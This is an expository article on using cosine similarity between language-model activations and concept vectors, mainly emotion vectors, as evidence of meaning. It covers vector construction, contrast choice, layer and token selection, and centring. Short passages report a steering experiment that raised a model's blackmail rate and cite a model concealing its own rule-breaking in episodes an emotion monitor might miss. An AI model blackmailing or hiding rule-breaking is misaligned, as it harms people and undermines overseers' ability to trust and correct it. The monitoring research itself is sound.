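# Cosine similarity between a model's activations and a concept vector as evidence of meaning

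## What the score measures and what it is taken to show

Cosine similarity measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Researchers who study the inner workings of large language models compare the numbers a model computes while processing a text with a second list built to stand for a concept, such as fear or honesty. They treat a high cosine as a sign that the model is representing the concept. That inference is open to question because shared vocabulary, a related topic, the reply the model is about to produce, or the geometry of the space can also raise the cosine.

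In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested the vectors on twelve short messages, each meant to evoke an emotion without naming it. In the message for "desperate", a user has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings left and has just received an eviction notice. The researchers compared the model's activations just before its reply with the emotion vectors, and the intended emotion generally scored high across the twelve messages. What this result shows about the eviction message depends on exactly what the score measures.

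### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step, which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. An activation is the value of the residual stream at one token after one layer.

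According to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), an activation typically consists of several thousand numbers, and models range from 30 layers or fewer to 80 or more. The eviction message is about thirty tokens long, so a 60-layer model would produce about 1,800 activations for it. Reporting a single score therefore requires choosing one of these activations, or averaging several, as the context representation, the vector that stands for the text. Sofroniew and colleagues chose the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", the last token before the reply starts, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. A colon has no emotional content of its own, so any match with the "desperate" vector there reflects what the model has computed from the preceding words.

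### Concepts as directions

Three numbers describe an arrow in ordinary space, and lengths and angles work the same way with thousands of numbers. The linear representation hypothesis is that models encode concepts as directions in this larger space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its popularity to a 2022 formulation by Elhage and colleagues, though the idea draws on the older finding that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between those for "man" and "woman". One activation can extend along many directions at once. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an activation for the Matterhorn would extend far along the directions for "tallness", "pyramid" and "peak". By the same logic, the activation for the eviction message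 should extend along directions for money, housing and a request for help, as well as desperation if it is present.

A concept vector is a direction in a model's activation space that researchers have labeled with a concept. They usually compute it by subtracting the average activation on contrast texts from the average on texts that express the concept, a method called difference-in-means. Using the vector to score a text further assumes, as *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) explains, that how far an activation extends along the direction rises steadily with the presence of the concept in the text.

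The assumption that models represent features as directions sometimes fails. Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which models represent every feature they use as a direction, from a weak one, on which they represent some features that way. The strong version has counterexamples. Several models represent the days of the week in a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral, and a single direction captures only part of either shape. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and success with one concept gives little assurance about the next. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location in the model, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. For example, "Claude represents desperation as a direction" is too loose to test, but researchers can test whether a particular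 vector at a particular layer of Sonnet 4.5 separates one given set of texts from another.

### Cosine and projection

Write *h* for the activation and *v* for the concept vector. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products gives the dot product, *h · v*. The length of a vector, written ‖*h*‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is then

$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|h\|\,\|v\|}$$

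For an activation vector *h* = (2, 3, 6) and a concept vector *v* = (1, −2, 2), the dot product is 2 − 6 + 12 = 8, and the lengths are √49 = 7 and √9 = 3. The cosine is therefore 8/21, or about 0.38, an angle of about 68 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

Many studies report the projection instead, which leaves out the division by the activation's length:

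$$\text{proj}_v(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|}$$

For the same two vectors, the projection is 8/3, or about 2.67. If every entry of *h* doubles, the projection doubles but the cosine stays at 0.38. The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, here 2.67 out of 7. It can therefore fall while the projection stays the same, if the activation grows in other directions. This might happen if a user followed the eviction message with a long question about spreadsheet formatting.

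What the sign of a cosine score means depends on what the concept was contrasted with when the vector was built. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built each vector from stories about a concept and stories about its opposite, so a negative cosine with their honesty vector points towards deception. The contrast for the "desperate" vector was the average over all 171 emotions. A positive score on that vector means "more like the desperate stories than like emotional stories in general", which is a weaker claim than "desperate".

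### Four claims a high score may support

Suppose the eviction message scores high on "desperate". People cite numbers like this for at least four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- The text contains words related to desperation.
- The text expresses desperation.
- The model represents desperation at that token.
- The model uses that representation when it produces its reply.

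Shared vocabulary is the first explanation to rule out for a high score. It is false when a message scores high but conveys desperation in language that has nothing in common with the texts used to build the vector. The eviction message is a less clean example of this than it looks. The instructions for the source stories barred the emotion word and its direct synonyms, but "A tenant receives an eviction notice" was one of the 100 story topics, and "bankrupt" is among the five output tokens that the "desperate" vector promotes most. Stories for every other emotion used the same topics, so subtracting the average should cancel much of the subject matter, though the score alone isn't enough to tell how much is left.

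The claim that the text expresses the concept can be false because the text contains matching words without the meaning, as a glossary of insolvency law might. It can also be false because the activation concerns something other than the text. Sofroniew and colleagues found the "loving" vector active on all twelve messages, including one that expresses no love, from a user whose phone is dying while someone tries to break into their apartment. They explain that the model is preparing a caring answer, and they have decent evidence for this. On prompts where the user's mood differs from that of a fitting reply, emotion scores at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with scores at the colon. Scores over the reply itself correlated at 0.87 with the colon scores and at 0.59 with the scores at the end of the user's message. A measurement at the colon is therefore better evidence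 about the coming reply than about the user, and the model can represent a concept that the text does not express.

The hardest of these questions to settle is whether the model represents desperation or something that usually accompanies it. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may represent situations instead of emotions. A person with no job, no savings and no home next month is desperate, and also has few options left. Stories about desperate people often describe narrowing options, so a vector built from them could pick up either. Peiris reinterprets published results and proposes experiments to separate the two readings but doesn't run them, so the paper offers a plausible alternative without refuting the emotion reading. The eviction message can't show which reading is right because it fits both, but a text about someone who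 has few options and is untroubled could.

A concept vector's label can differ from what the model encodes. Lee and colleagues recount an example from a model of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to read white and black stones from its activations reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. A researcher using a "white" vector would have been measuring something only loosely related to what the model encodes.

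The score may sometimes be high where there is no relevant concept. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that 51.5% of the emotion vectors' peaks on ordinary text fell on tokens that carry no concept, such as structural markers. This was better than the 66.0% for 200 random directions.

The claim that the model uses the information is false when the information is present in the activation but nothing downstream depends on it. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only eight emotion projections from two small Qwen models. The classifiers distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy, which shows that a separately trained classifier can use the information. When the researchers removed the emotion directions from the models' processing,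 accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions of matched size. The "desperate" vector has larger effects in Sonnet 4.5, where adding it to the activations (steering) raised the rate of blackmail in one test scenario from 22% to 72%. In both studies, the researchers had to intervene on the model to learn how much these directions affected its behavior.

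### What it means for a score to track a concept

"Reliably tracks" needs a meaning that someone can check. A workable one consists of comparisons between texts:

- When the wording stays nearly fixed and the meaning changes, the score moves with the meaning. "My landlord has just served the eviction notice" should score above "My landlord has just withdrawn the eviction notice".
- When the wording changes and the meaning stays fixed, the score stays about where it was. "The bailiffs come on Friday, nobody has hired me since last spring and the account is at zero" shares almost no content words with the original message and should score much the same.
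- Both results hold for this concept more than for others. If "sad", "nervous" and "angry" rise just as much, the vector registers bad news.

A score needs to pass all of these tests together. A detector for the word "served" would get the landlord pair right, and a vector that gave every text the same score would pass the paraphrase test. The natural yardstick for "about where it was" is the gap that a real change of meaning produces, and scores for paraphrases should vary much less than that. Some rise in the scores for other concepts is to be expected, because related emotions have vectors that point in similar directions. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that cosines for different concepts can have different averages and spreads, so a raw 0.2 on one concept is not directly comparable to a raw 0.3 on another.

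The usual summary of scores over many texts is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores above a randomly chosen text without it. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so scores between 0.1 and 0.2 can give the same AUROC as scores between 0.5 and 0.9. Scherbakov and colleagues left one genre of story out when building their 1,036 vectors, then classified stories from that genre and got median AUROCs of 0.999 to 1.000. But any difference between the two sets of texts can raise the AUROC, and stories about honesty and stories about deception will often differ in vocabulary as well as meaning. A high AUROC is evidence that the score tracks the concept only to the extent that meaning varies independently of wording in the test texts.

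### Who relies on these scores

Much of the interest comes from monitoring, where a developer wants a warning before or while a model misbehaves. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes vectors for character traits such as "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a propensity to make up facts. The "evil" vector tended to activate before the model gave an evil response. The researchers also scored conversations from a large public chat dataset and trained models on the highest- and lowest-scoring samples. The high-scoring samples induced more of the trait, even after a filter had removed those that openly showed it. This is stronger support than a cosine alone because the researchers checked how the trained models behaved.

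Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the same idea to a model's whole persona. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and defined the axis as a model's average activation as an assistant minus its average activation across the roles. They then tracked the projection onto this axis through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Coding and writing help kept the models near the assistant end, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. Position on the axis after a first turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next. But "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures departure from the default persona, so treating it as a measure of harm would overstate how harmful the angel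 is. Keeping the projection from dropping below a typical level still cut harmful responses to persona-based attacks by nearly 60% according to the paper, or roughly half according to Anthropic's summary, without a loss on capability tests.

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that emotion vectors could also serve as real-time monitors, with a surge in the "desperate" score triggering closer scrutiny of the output or human review. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanied the model, already lists emotion probes among its welfare assessment methods. When the vectors are used for monitoring, a low score is taken to show that nothing is wrong. Peiris points out that the card used other tools to analyse episodes in which the model concealed its own rule-breaking, and reported no emotion scores for them. If those scores were flat, a monitor based on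 "desperate" would not have flagged the episodes.

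## Building a vector that stands for the concept

An error in a concept vector affects every score computed from it. If the "desperate" score stays flat while a model breaks rules, the model may not be representing desperation, or the vector may point in a different direction from the one the model uses. Researchers can't tell which from the vector's label, because its direction depends on the texts they averaged and the texts they subtracted.

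### Difference-in-means

Call the collection of texts that express the concept *D*⁺ and the collection of contrast texts *D*⁻. The researcher runs every text through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages them over the tokens of each text *x* to get one vector per text, *h̄*(*x*). The difference-in-means vector is then

$$v = \frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x \in D^+} \bar{h}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x \in D^-} \bar{h}(x)$$

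What the two collections share on average cancels out, leaving a vector that contains every average difference between them, including any unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a toy model has three numbers per activation, where the first tracks the concept, the second tracks being a story, and the third tracks first-person narration. If the concept texts average (4, 5, 3) and the contrast texts average (1, 5, 2), subtracting the second average from the first gives the vector (3, 0, 1). The story component cancels, but the vector includes some first-person narration because the concept texts happened to use it a little more. The vector is still close to the pure concept direction, with a cosine of 0.95, but an activation of (0, 0, 1), which contains none of the concept, has a cosine of 0.32 with the vector.

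### The recipe behind the emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics, for about 205,000 stories in all. They read a random sample of stories for thirty of the emotions to check that the intended feeling came across, then turned the stories into vectors.

The researchers averaged activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, when the emotion should be apparent. This leaves out the opening, where a story about a towed car may read much the same whether its owner is about to feel angry or afraid. The average weights all later tokens equally, including those that only advance the plot, so it also includes features that persist through the story, such as its narrator or tense.

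Averaging over 1,200 stories then removes details of individual stories, such as names, jobs and weather, but keeps whatever the stories for one emotion tend to repeat. The model was instructed to convey the emotion indirectly, through means such as body language and physical sensations, and it reused some gestures. In two of the five sample stories printed for "nervous", a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans, so the vector may partly stand for sweaty palms. But the same gesture also appears in the samples for "guilty" and "desperate", so the next step should remove some of it.

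Subtracting the average over all the emotions removes the shared topics, the style of short fiction and emotionality itself. Each vector is then a difference from a common average, so before any rescaling the 171 vectors add up to zero, and so do any activation's dot products with them. Even a very emotional text therefore can't score high on every emotion, and a tax form will score positive on some emotions unless all its dot products are exactly zero.

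The researchers found that matters unrelated to emotion could still influence the measurements, so they added a cleaning step. They generated dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant discuss code, facts or work tasks without any emotional content, and ran a principal component analysis on the activations. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the leading directions that together explain 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. If the columns of *U* hold those directions, the cleaned vector is

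$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v$$

The step removes differences that neutral dialogues also show, probably including whether a passage contains code. It works less well on features such as narrators and gestures, which vary between stories but hardly at all between dialogues, because the neutral set contains no fiction. It can also remove too much. Formality surely varies between neutral dialogues, so someone building a "formality" vector this way might delete much of the concept.

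Cleaning the emotion vectors seems to have mattered little. It reduced fluctuations from token to token, but the qualitative findings held without it. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that each vector was generally most active in the passages of the source stories that convey its emotion. This is decent evidence that the vectors don't represent a constant background feature such as tense. It is weaker evidence that they don't represent something like sweaty palms, which occur in exactly those passages, and the researchers expect that some confounds remain.

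### The contrast sets the direction

The choice of contrast matters even with perfect stories. The two largest axes of variation among the emotion vectors roughly match pleasantness and arousal as people rate them (correlations of 0.81 and 0.66). Place four emotions on those axes with invented coordinates: calm at (1, −1), excited at (1, 1), gloomy at (−1, −1) and anxious at (−1, 1). Then:

- Calm minus excited is (0, −2), a pure measure of low arousal.
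- Calm minus gloomy is (2, 0), a pure measure of pleasantness.
- Calm minus anxious is (2, −2), an equal mix of both.

The vectors from the excited and gloomy contrasts are at right angles, so a text's score on one can't be used to predict its score on the other. A researcher could still label all three vectors "calm", and each would separate calm stories from the contrast stories used to build it.

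Scherbakov and colleagues criticize the average-emotion contrast. They argue that most of the other emotions are negative, so a "calm" vector built against the average mostly points from unpleasant to pleasant, and its meaning changes with the list of emotions. They add that the stories for different emotions come from separate requests, so topic, register and plot can differ along with the emotion.

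A vector for a single word also depends on the word it is contrasted with. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, built vectors from lists of clues in a word-guessing game. For "bank" against "treasury", both lists might contain *money* and *finance*, while only the bank list has *teller* and *account* and only the treasury list has *bonds* and *reserve*. The shared clues cancel out, and the remaining ones should distinguish banks from treasuries, so a text about government bonds could score low on this "bank" vector despite being about finance. They also built "bank" vectors against "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund".

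They also warn that two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format, and that the vector can encode those differences instead of the concept. They therefore discarded any pair of clue lists whose lengths differed by more than two tokens.

The same two words can produce different vectors, depending on how the vector is built. As a baseline, Wang and colleagues took the difference between the two words' input embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to words before any layer processes them. They then compared how well each kind of vector pushed Llama-3.1-8B towards the target word. On sentence openings that already suggested that word, the clue-based vectors averaged 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the embedding differences averaged 0.43.

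### Pairs of opposites

To control the contrast, Scherbakov and colleagues define every vector by a pair, a concept and its antagonist. Each of their 1,036 pairs starts from a description of one or two sentences. In the description for "genuine goal pursuit" against "reward hacking", one agent works towards the intended objective while another finds ways to collect credit without achieving it. A language model then writes a set-up and two stories that develop it, one for each side, or "pole", of the pair. Ten set-ups, ten genres, five languages and two generator models give 1,000 stories per pole. The full collection of about 2 million stories cost roughly $500 to generate.

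In six open models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, each vector is the difference between the two poles' average activations, again without the first 50 tokens. Because both stories start from the same set-up, the subtraction should cancel topic and characters more thoroughly than it can with independently written stories. It doesn't cancel differences that come with the pole itself, including wording.

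Using named opposites doesn't remove pleasantness either, because most of the pairs set something good against something bad. Scherbakov and colleagues looked for directions that the 1,036 vectors share and found one that accounted for 23 to 25% of the vectors' total squared length. They identify it as valence, the positive–negative axis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for earning trust against breaking trust has a cosine of 0.90 with this axis. The square of 0.90 is 0.81, so about four fifths of the vector's squared length is general goodness. Named opposites make a vector's meaning easier to state, but on this evidence they don't solve the problem that the researchers raised about "calm".

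Closely related concepts also remain hard to tell apart by score. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth against coldness and the vector for empathy against indifference have a cosine of 0.943, so a text can hardly score high on one and low on the other. The two directions are still distinct, since the distance from every concept to its nearest neighbor is more than 2.4 times the estimated noise.

Subtracting activations on stories about an explicit opposite is ambiguous, because it gives the same vector whether the concept stories or the opposite stories differ from ordinary text. If activations on honest stories resemble those on any other story, and only deception shifts them, then the "honesty" vector is a deception detector with its sign reversed. Scoring neutral texts would help, because it would show whether they fall nearer to the concept stories or the opposite stories.

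### How many stories a vector needs

Scherbakov and colleagues tested how stable a concept vector is by building it twice from different stories. With only 8 stories per pole, a vector already classified held-out stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two such vectors built independently had a median cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47, an angle of more than 60 degrees.

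Both results can hold at once because the sampling error spreads over thousands of dimensions. When such a vector scores new stories, the error adds a little random variation to each projection without favoring either pole, while the component along the concept adds a consistent gap between the poles. The ranking therefore holds even though the error makes up more than half of the vector's squared length. Good classification shows that a vector has a useful component along the concept, but it doesn't show that the vector's whole direction is accurate, and a cosine score depends on the whole direction.

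Some concepts need many more stories than others, including several that matter for monitoring. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization (pursuing a goal other than the intended one) were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilize in every model. Researchers can use a small pilot to identify such concepts, because across pairs the AUROC from 8 stories correlated at 0.77 to 0.82 with the vector's stability at 250 stories per pole.

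### What an unstable vector does to a score

The agreement between two vectors gives an estimate of how far each is from the direction they both approximate. Write *u* for that underlying direction, with length 1, and treat each estimate as *u* plus an error:

$$v_1 = u + e_1, \qquad v_2 = u + e_2$$

Assume that the errors are independent and have the same length σ. In thousands of dimensions, independent random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to *u*, so

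$$r = \cos(v_1, v_2) \approx \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \cos(v_1, u) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

If the activation *h* is also unrelated to the error, the measured score is the true one multiplied by the same factor:

$$\cos(h, v_1) \approx \sqrt{r}\,\cos(h, u)$$

If two vectors have a cosine of 0.45 with each other, each therefore has a cosine of about 0.67 with the underlying direction. A text whose true cosine with that direction is 0.45 would then score about 0.30 against either vector. Two studies of the same model could report 0.30 and 0.45 for the same text only because the first used 8 stories per pole to build its vector and the second used 1,000.

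The table applies this to the published agreement figures; the last two columns are calculated.

| Stories per pole | Held-out AUROC | Agreement of two vectors | Cosine with underlying direction | A true 0.45 reads as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 | 0.62–0.69 | 0.28–0.31 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.43 |
| 500 | – | 0.994–0.995 | 0.997 | 0.45 |

If the independence assumption holds, using 16 times as many stories should divide σ² by 16 and raise an agreement of 0.39–0.47 to 0.91–0.93. Scherbakov and colleagues observed agreement in that range with 128 stories, so the assumption works well for stories drawn at random from one pool.

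At 500 stories the same formula predicts about 0.98, and the observed agreement is higher, probably because the stories were sampled differently. For the smaller samples, the researchers drew the honest and deceptive stories independently, so eight honest stories might be mostly Russian diaries and eight deceptive ones mostly English memos. In the 500-story comparison, they kept each honest story paired with the deceptive story from the same set-up. With this pairing, far fewer stories are probably needed to reach the same agreement.

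The correction is seriously limited because *u* is only what the two vectors have in common. If every story comes from one generator that often mentions sweaty palms, that pattern enters both vectors and raises their agreement. In the toy model, adding more stories of the same kind would bring the vector closer to (3, 0, 1), but it would never reach (3, 0, 0).

### Other writers, formats and speakers

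Changing the model that wrote the stories reveals this kind of shared error. When Scherbakov and colleagues built one vector from each generator's stories, the two vectors had a median cosine of about 0.87. With 500 stories per pole from each generator, random sampling alone would have left the cosine above 0.99. The gap is therefore systematic, and more stories from either generator would not close it.

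Changing the generator barely affected AUROC. A vector built from one generator's stories classified the other's with an AUROC of 0.993 to 0.998. Language made less difference than the generator. A vector from one language's stories had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with a vector from the other four languages, and the corresponding figure for genre was about 0.92.

Two vectors with a cosine of 0.87 are about 30 degrees apart, so the same text can score quite differently on each. If a text scores 0.45 on the first vector, its score on the second could geometrically be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.83. It would be about 0.39 if the text's activation had no component along the part of the second vector that is perpendicular to the first. The stories behind the emotion vectors all came from Sonnet 4.5 itself, so resampling them could not reveal errors caused by that model's writing habits. Scherbakov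 and colleagues mix generators in their final vectors, which dilutes each generator's habits but can't remove habits the generators share.

The format in which the model receives the stories matters less. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories as bare text, as a user's message, as an assistant's reply, and with or without a description of the pair. Average agreement between formats ranged from 0.90 to 0.98. The lowest figures come from comparisons between a base model and its instruction-tuned version that also changed the format, so format alone probably has a smaller effect than they suggest. Concepts about how a response is produced or presented, such as verbosity and calibrated certainty, shifted most, while emotional and moral ones, such as comforting against tormenting, barely changed. Someone measuring verbosity in chat replies would therefore probably get a better vector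 by building it from chat replies.

The direction of an emotion vector can depend greatly on whether the current speaker is the one who has the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which a person and an AI assistant each had an assigned emotion. For each emotion, they built one vector from the turns of the party who had it and another from the other party's turns. The two vectors were nearly at right angles. Which party was human hardly mattered. For example, the vector built from a frightened person's own turns closely resembled the one built from a frightened assistant's own turns.

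The original story vectors lie closer to the vectors from a speaker's own turns, so a low "afraid" score on an assistant's reply is weak evidence that the model has lost track of a user's fear. The model may represent that fear along a different direction. The usual sanity checks would not reveal this, because the 171 emotions have much the same pattern of similarities in both sets of vectors.

### From stories to pictures

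In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the story recipe on images as well as stories. In three open models that accept both text and images, they built vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from seven sources. These were three sets of stories, each from a different generator, two collections of real faces, a set of synthetic portraits and a set of synthetic scenes. They kept the recipe's main steps, including subtracting the average emotion and removing neutral components.

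Within a single model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosines of only 0.15 to 0.31. Each vector probably contains much that is specific to its source, such as the conventions of a story or the look of a face. If both were instead unbiased estimates of one "anger" direction, they would be very poor estimates.

The text and image vectors still had some structure in common. Xing and colleagues fitted a rotation that lined up the two sets of vectors for five emotions, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sources, the cosine for the emotion left out rose to between 0.29 and 0.53. For the fourth, a collection of real faces called RAF-DB, it reached only 0.08 to 0.21. In all three models, disgust was also closer to happiness, and fear closer to anger, in the RAF-DB vectors. The arrangement of the six emotions depended more on the image source than on the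 model. The median correlation between arrangements was 0.95 between models using the same source and 0.66 between sources in the same model.

Nevertheless, adding a text-derived vector to the activations at the image positions changed how a model interpreted a face about as much as adding an image-derived one. This may be because the two vectors share a component that affects the model's answer. By the square-root rule, vectors with a cosine of 0.15 to 0.31 between them could each have a cosine of 0.39 to 0.56 with a common direction. This explanation is a conjecture, since a model could also respond similarly to two directions that have little in common. Either way, two vectors with nearly the same effect on a model can have very different cosines with the same activation, so a cutoff chosen with story vectors can't be reused with image vectors.

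## Taking the measurement: layer, token, centring and choice of metric

A researcher who has a concept vector still has to choose which layer to measure, which token or average of tokens represents the text, whether to subtract the average activation first, and whether to report a cosine or a projection. Each choice can change the score of the same text. In an example below, subtracting the average activation lowers the score of a text with no trace of the concept from 0.29 to 0. A published score of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states all four choices.

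### Which layer

The activation and the concept vector have to come from the same layer, because a concept's direction can change from one layer to the next. In the earliest layers, an activation is mostly the model's stored vector for the token, so scores there depend heavily on individual words. In the last layers, the activation increasingly reflects the model's prediction of the next token.

Researchers studying the meaning of a passage usually measure between these extremes, closer to the later end. Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way through Sonnet 4.5. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) used 75% depth in seven open models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) averages cosines over roughly the last 30% of layers, so that the result doesn't depend on the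 choice of a single layer.

There is some evidence that activations depend more on context in higher layers. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, studied three early language models, ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and found that in all three the vectors for the same word in different sentences became less alike in higher layers. The activation for "notice" should therefore differ more between an eviction notice and a bake sale notice if the researcher measures it in a higher layer.

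Earlier studies had found that cosines in the last layers agreed poorly with human ratings of word similarity, which suggested that those layers represent meaning badly. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the problem to a few dimensions with unusually large values. Once they put all dimensions on the same scale, the late layers of four models matched the human ratings about as well as the middle layers, or better. A low score in a late layer may therefore be due to the metric.

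Researchers should choose the layer using different texts from those in the final test. If they try 60 layers on the test texts and report the best AUROC, that score is partly due to luck.

### Which token, or which average

Measuring at the last token of a message has the advantage that its activation can reflect the whole message, while an early token may come before the decisive words. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that activations at the colon before the reply reflected the coming reply more than the user, so the end is the wrong place to measure for some questions. Averaging over the message stays closer to what the text expresses, smooths out quirks of single tokens, and matches how researchers usually build the concept vector.

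The first token can dominate an average over tokens. Aparin and Gaintseva found that its activation can be disproportionately long in Llama and Qwen models, where it acts as an "attention sink", a token that receives a large share of attention whatever it contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation of activation length was 7% of the mean when they compared only last prompt tokens, and 479% when they pooled all prompt tokens. If the first activation in the thirty-token eviction message were 100 times as long as each of the others, the other 29 couldn't outweigh it even if they all pointed the same way. The average would mostly reflect an activation computed without the rest of the message.

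Leaving out the first token may not remove its influence entirely. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the other tokens become more aligned with the sink token at deeper layers.

The result also depends on whether the researcher averages over tokens before or after computing the cosine. Suppose one token's activation has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the concept vector, and another's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.7. The average of the two cosines is 0.40. If the researcher averages the activations first, the cosine is only 0.17, because the longer activation dominates the average. This figure assumes that the components of the two activations perpendicular to the concept vector are also perpendicular to each other.

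Text length can also affect a cosine. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measured how closely activations for code in various programming languages align with activations for English. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the rank correlation between this alignment and the average length of the code reached 0.96 in absolute value. A comparison between texts with and without a concept should therefore match them for length.

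### Why unrelated activations look alike

Ethayarajh found that activations are anisotropic, meaning that they tend to share directions instead of spreading evenly over all of them. If they were spread evenly, two random activations would have a cosine near 0. In GPT-2, two randomly chosen words had an average cosine of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer. A high cosine therefore doesn't always show similarity. If two uses of a word have a cosine of 0.95 but random words average 0.99, the two uses are less alike than random words are.

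Current models show the same tendency, though the pattern across layers varies. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports a sharp rise at the second layer followed by a decrease. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between random activations in Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

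These averages give a rough idea of how much of an activation is common to all texts. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared mean of length *m* and a part of length *s* specific to the text, and that the specific parts are at right angles to the mean and to each other. The average cosine between two activations is then

$$c = \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = m\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}}$$

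The last column of the table applies this formula with the mean set to length 10.

| Model | Average cosine of random pairs | Source | Text-specific length for a mean of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues | 1.0 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues | 1.0 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | Holmström and colleagues | 2.3 |
| StarEncoder | 0.94 (lowest layer) | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* | 2.5 |
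| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84 (lowest layer) | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* | 4.4 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74 (lowest layer) | *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* | 5.9 |

"Lowest layer" means the layer where the average was lowest. The calculation is crude because activations differ in length and share more than a mean. Still, the shared part is larger than the specific part even in CodeLlama, and about ten times as large in Qwen3-8B.

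### Centring

A difference-in-means vector is already centred in one respect, because the subtraction cancels the shared mean. The activation being scored still contains that mean unless the researcher removes it. If random pairs of activations have a cosine of 0.99, each activation's cosine with a concept vector will therefore be close to the shared mean's cosine with that vector, which need not be 0.99. It may not be zero either, even though the subtraction cancelled the mean from the vector.

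Here is a constructed example. The shared mean has length 10, of which 3 lies along a concept vector of length 1. Each text adds 3 in directions unrelated to either. A text with the concept adds a further 1 along the concept vector. By Pythagoras, the part of the mean at right angles to the concept vector has a squared length of 100 − 9 = 91, which gives these scores:

| | Dot product with the concept vector | Length of the activation | Score |
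|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text, uncentred | 3 | √(9 + 91 + 9) = 10.44 | 0.29 |
| Concept text, uncentred | 4 | √(16 + 91 + 9) = 10.77 | 0.37 |
| Neutral text, centred | 0 | √9 = 3 | 0 |
| Concept text, centred | 1 | √(1 + 9) = 3.16 | 0.32 |

Without centring, the neutral text scores 0.29, which could be mistaken for evidence of the concept, and the concept text scores only 0.08 higher. If the mean's component along the vector were −3 instead, the neutral text would score −0.29 and the concept text −0.20, and a reader might conclude that the concept text expresses the opposite of the concept. With centring, the neutral text would score 0 and the concept text 0.32 in both cases.

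The problem is worse with proportions like Qwen3-8B's. If the mean stays the same but the text-specific part has length 1, every possible text scores between about 0.20 and 0.39. Scores of 0.25 and 0.35 would then be far apart within that range, although both might look like moderate matches.

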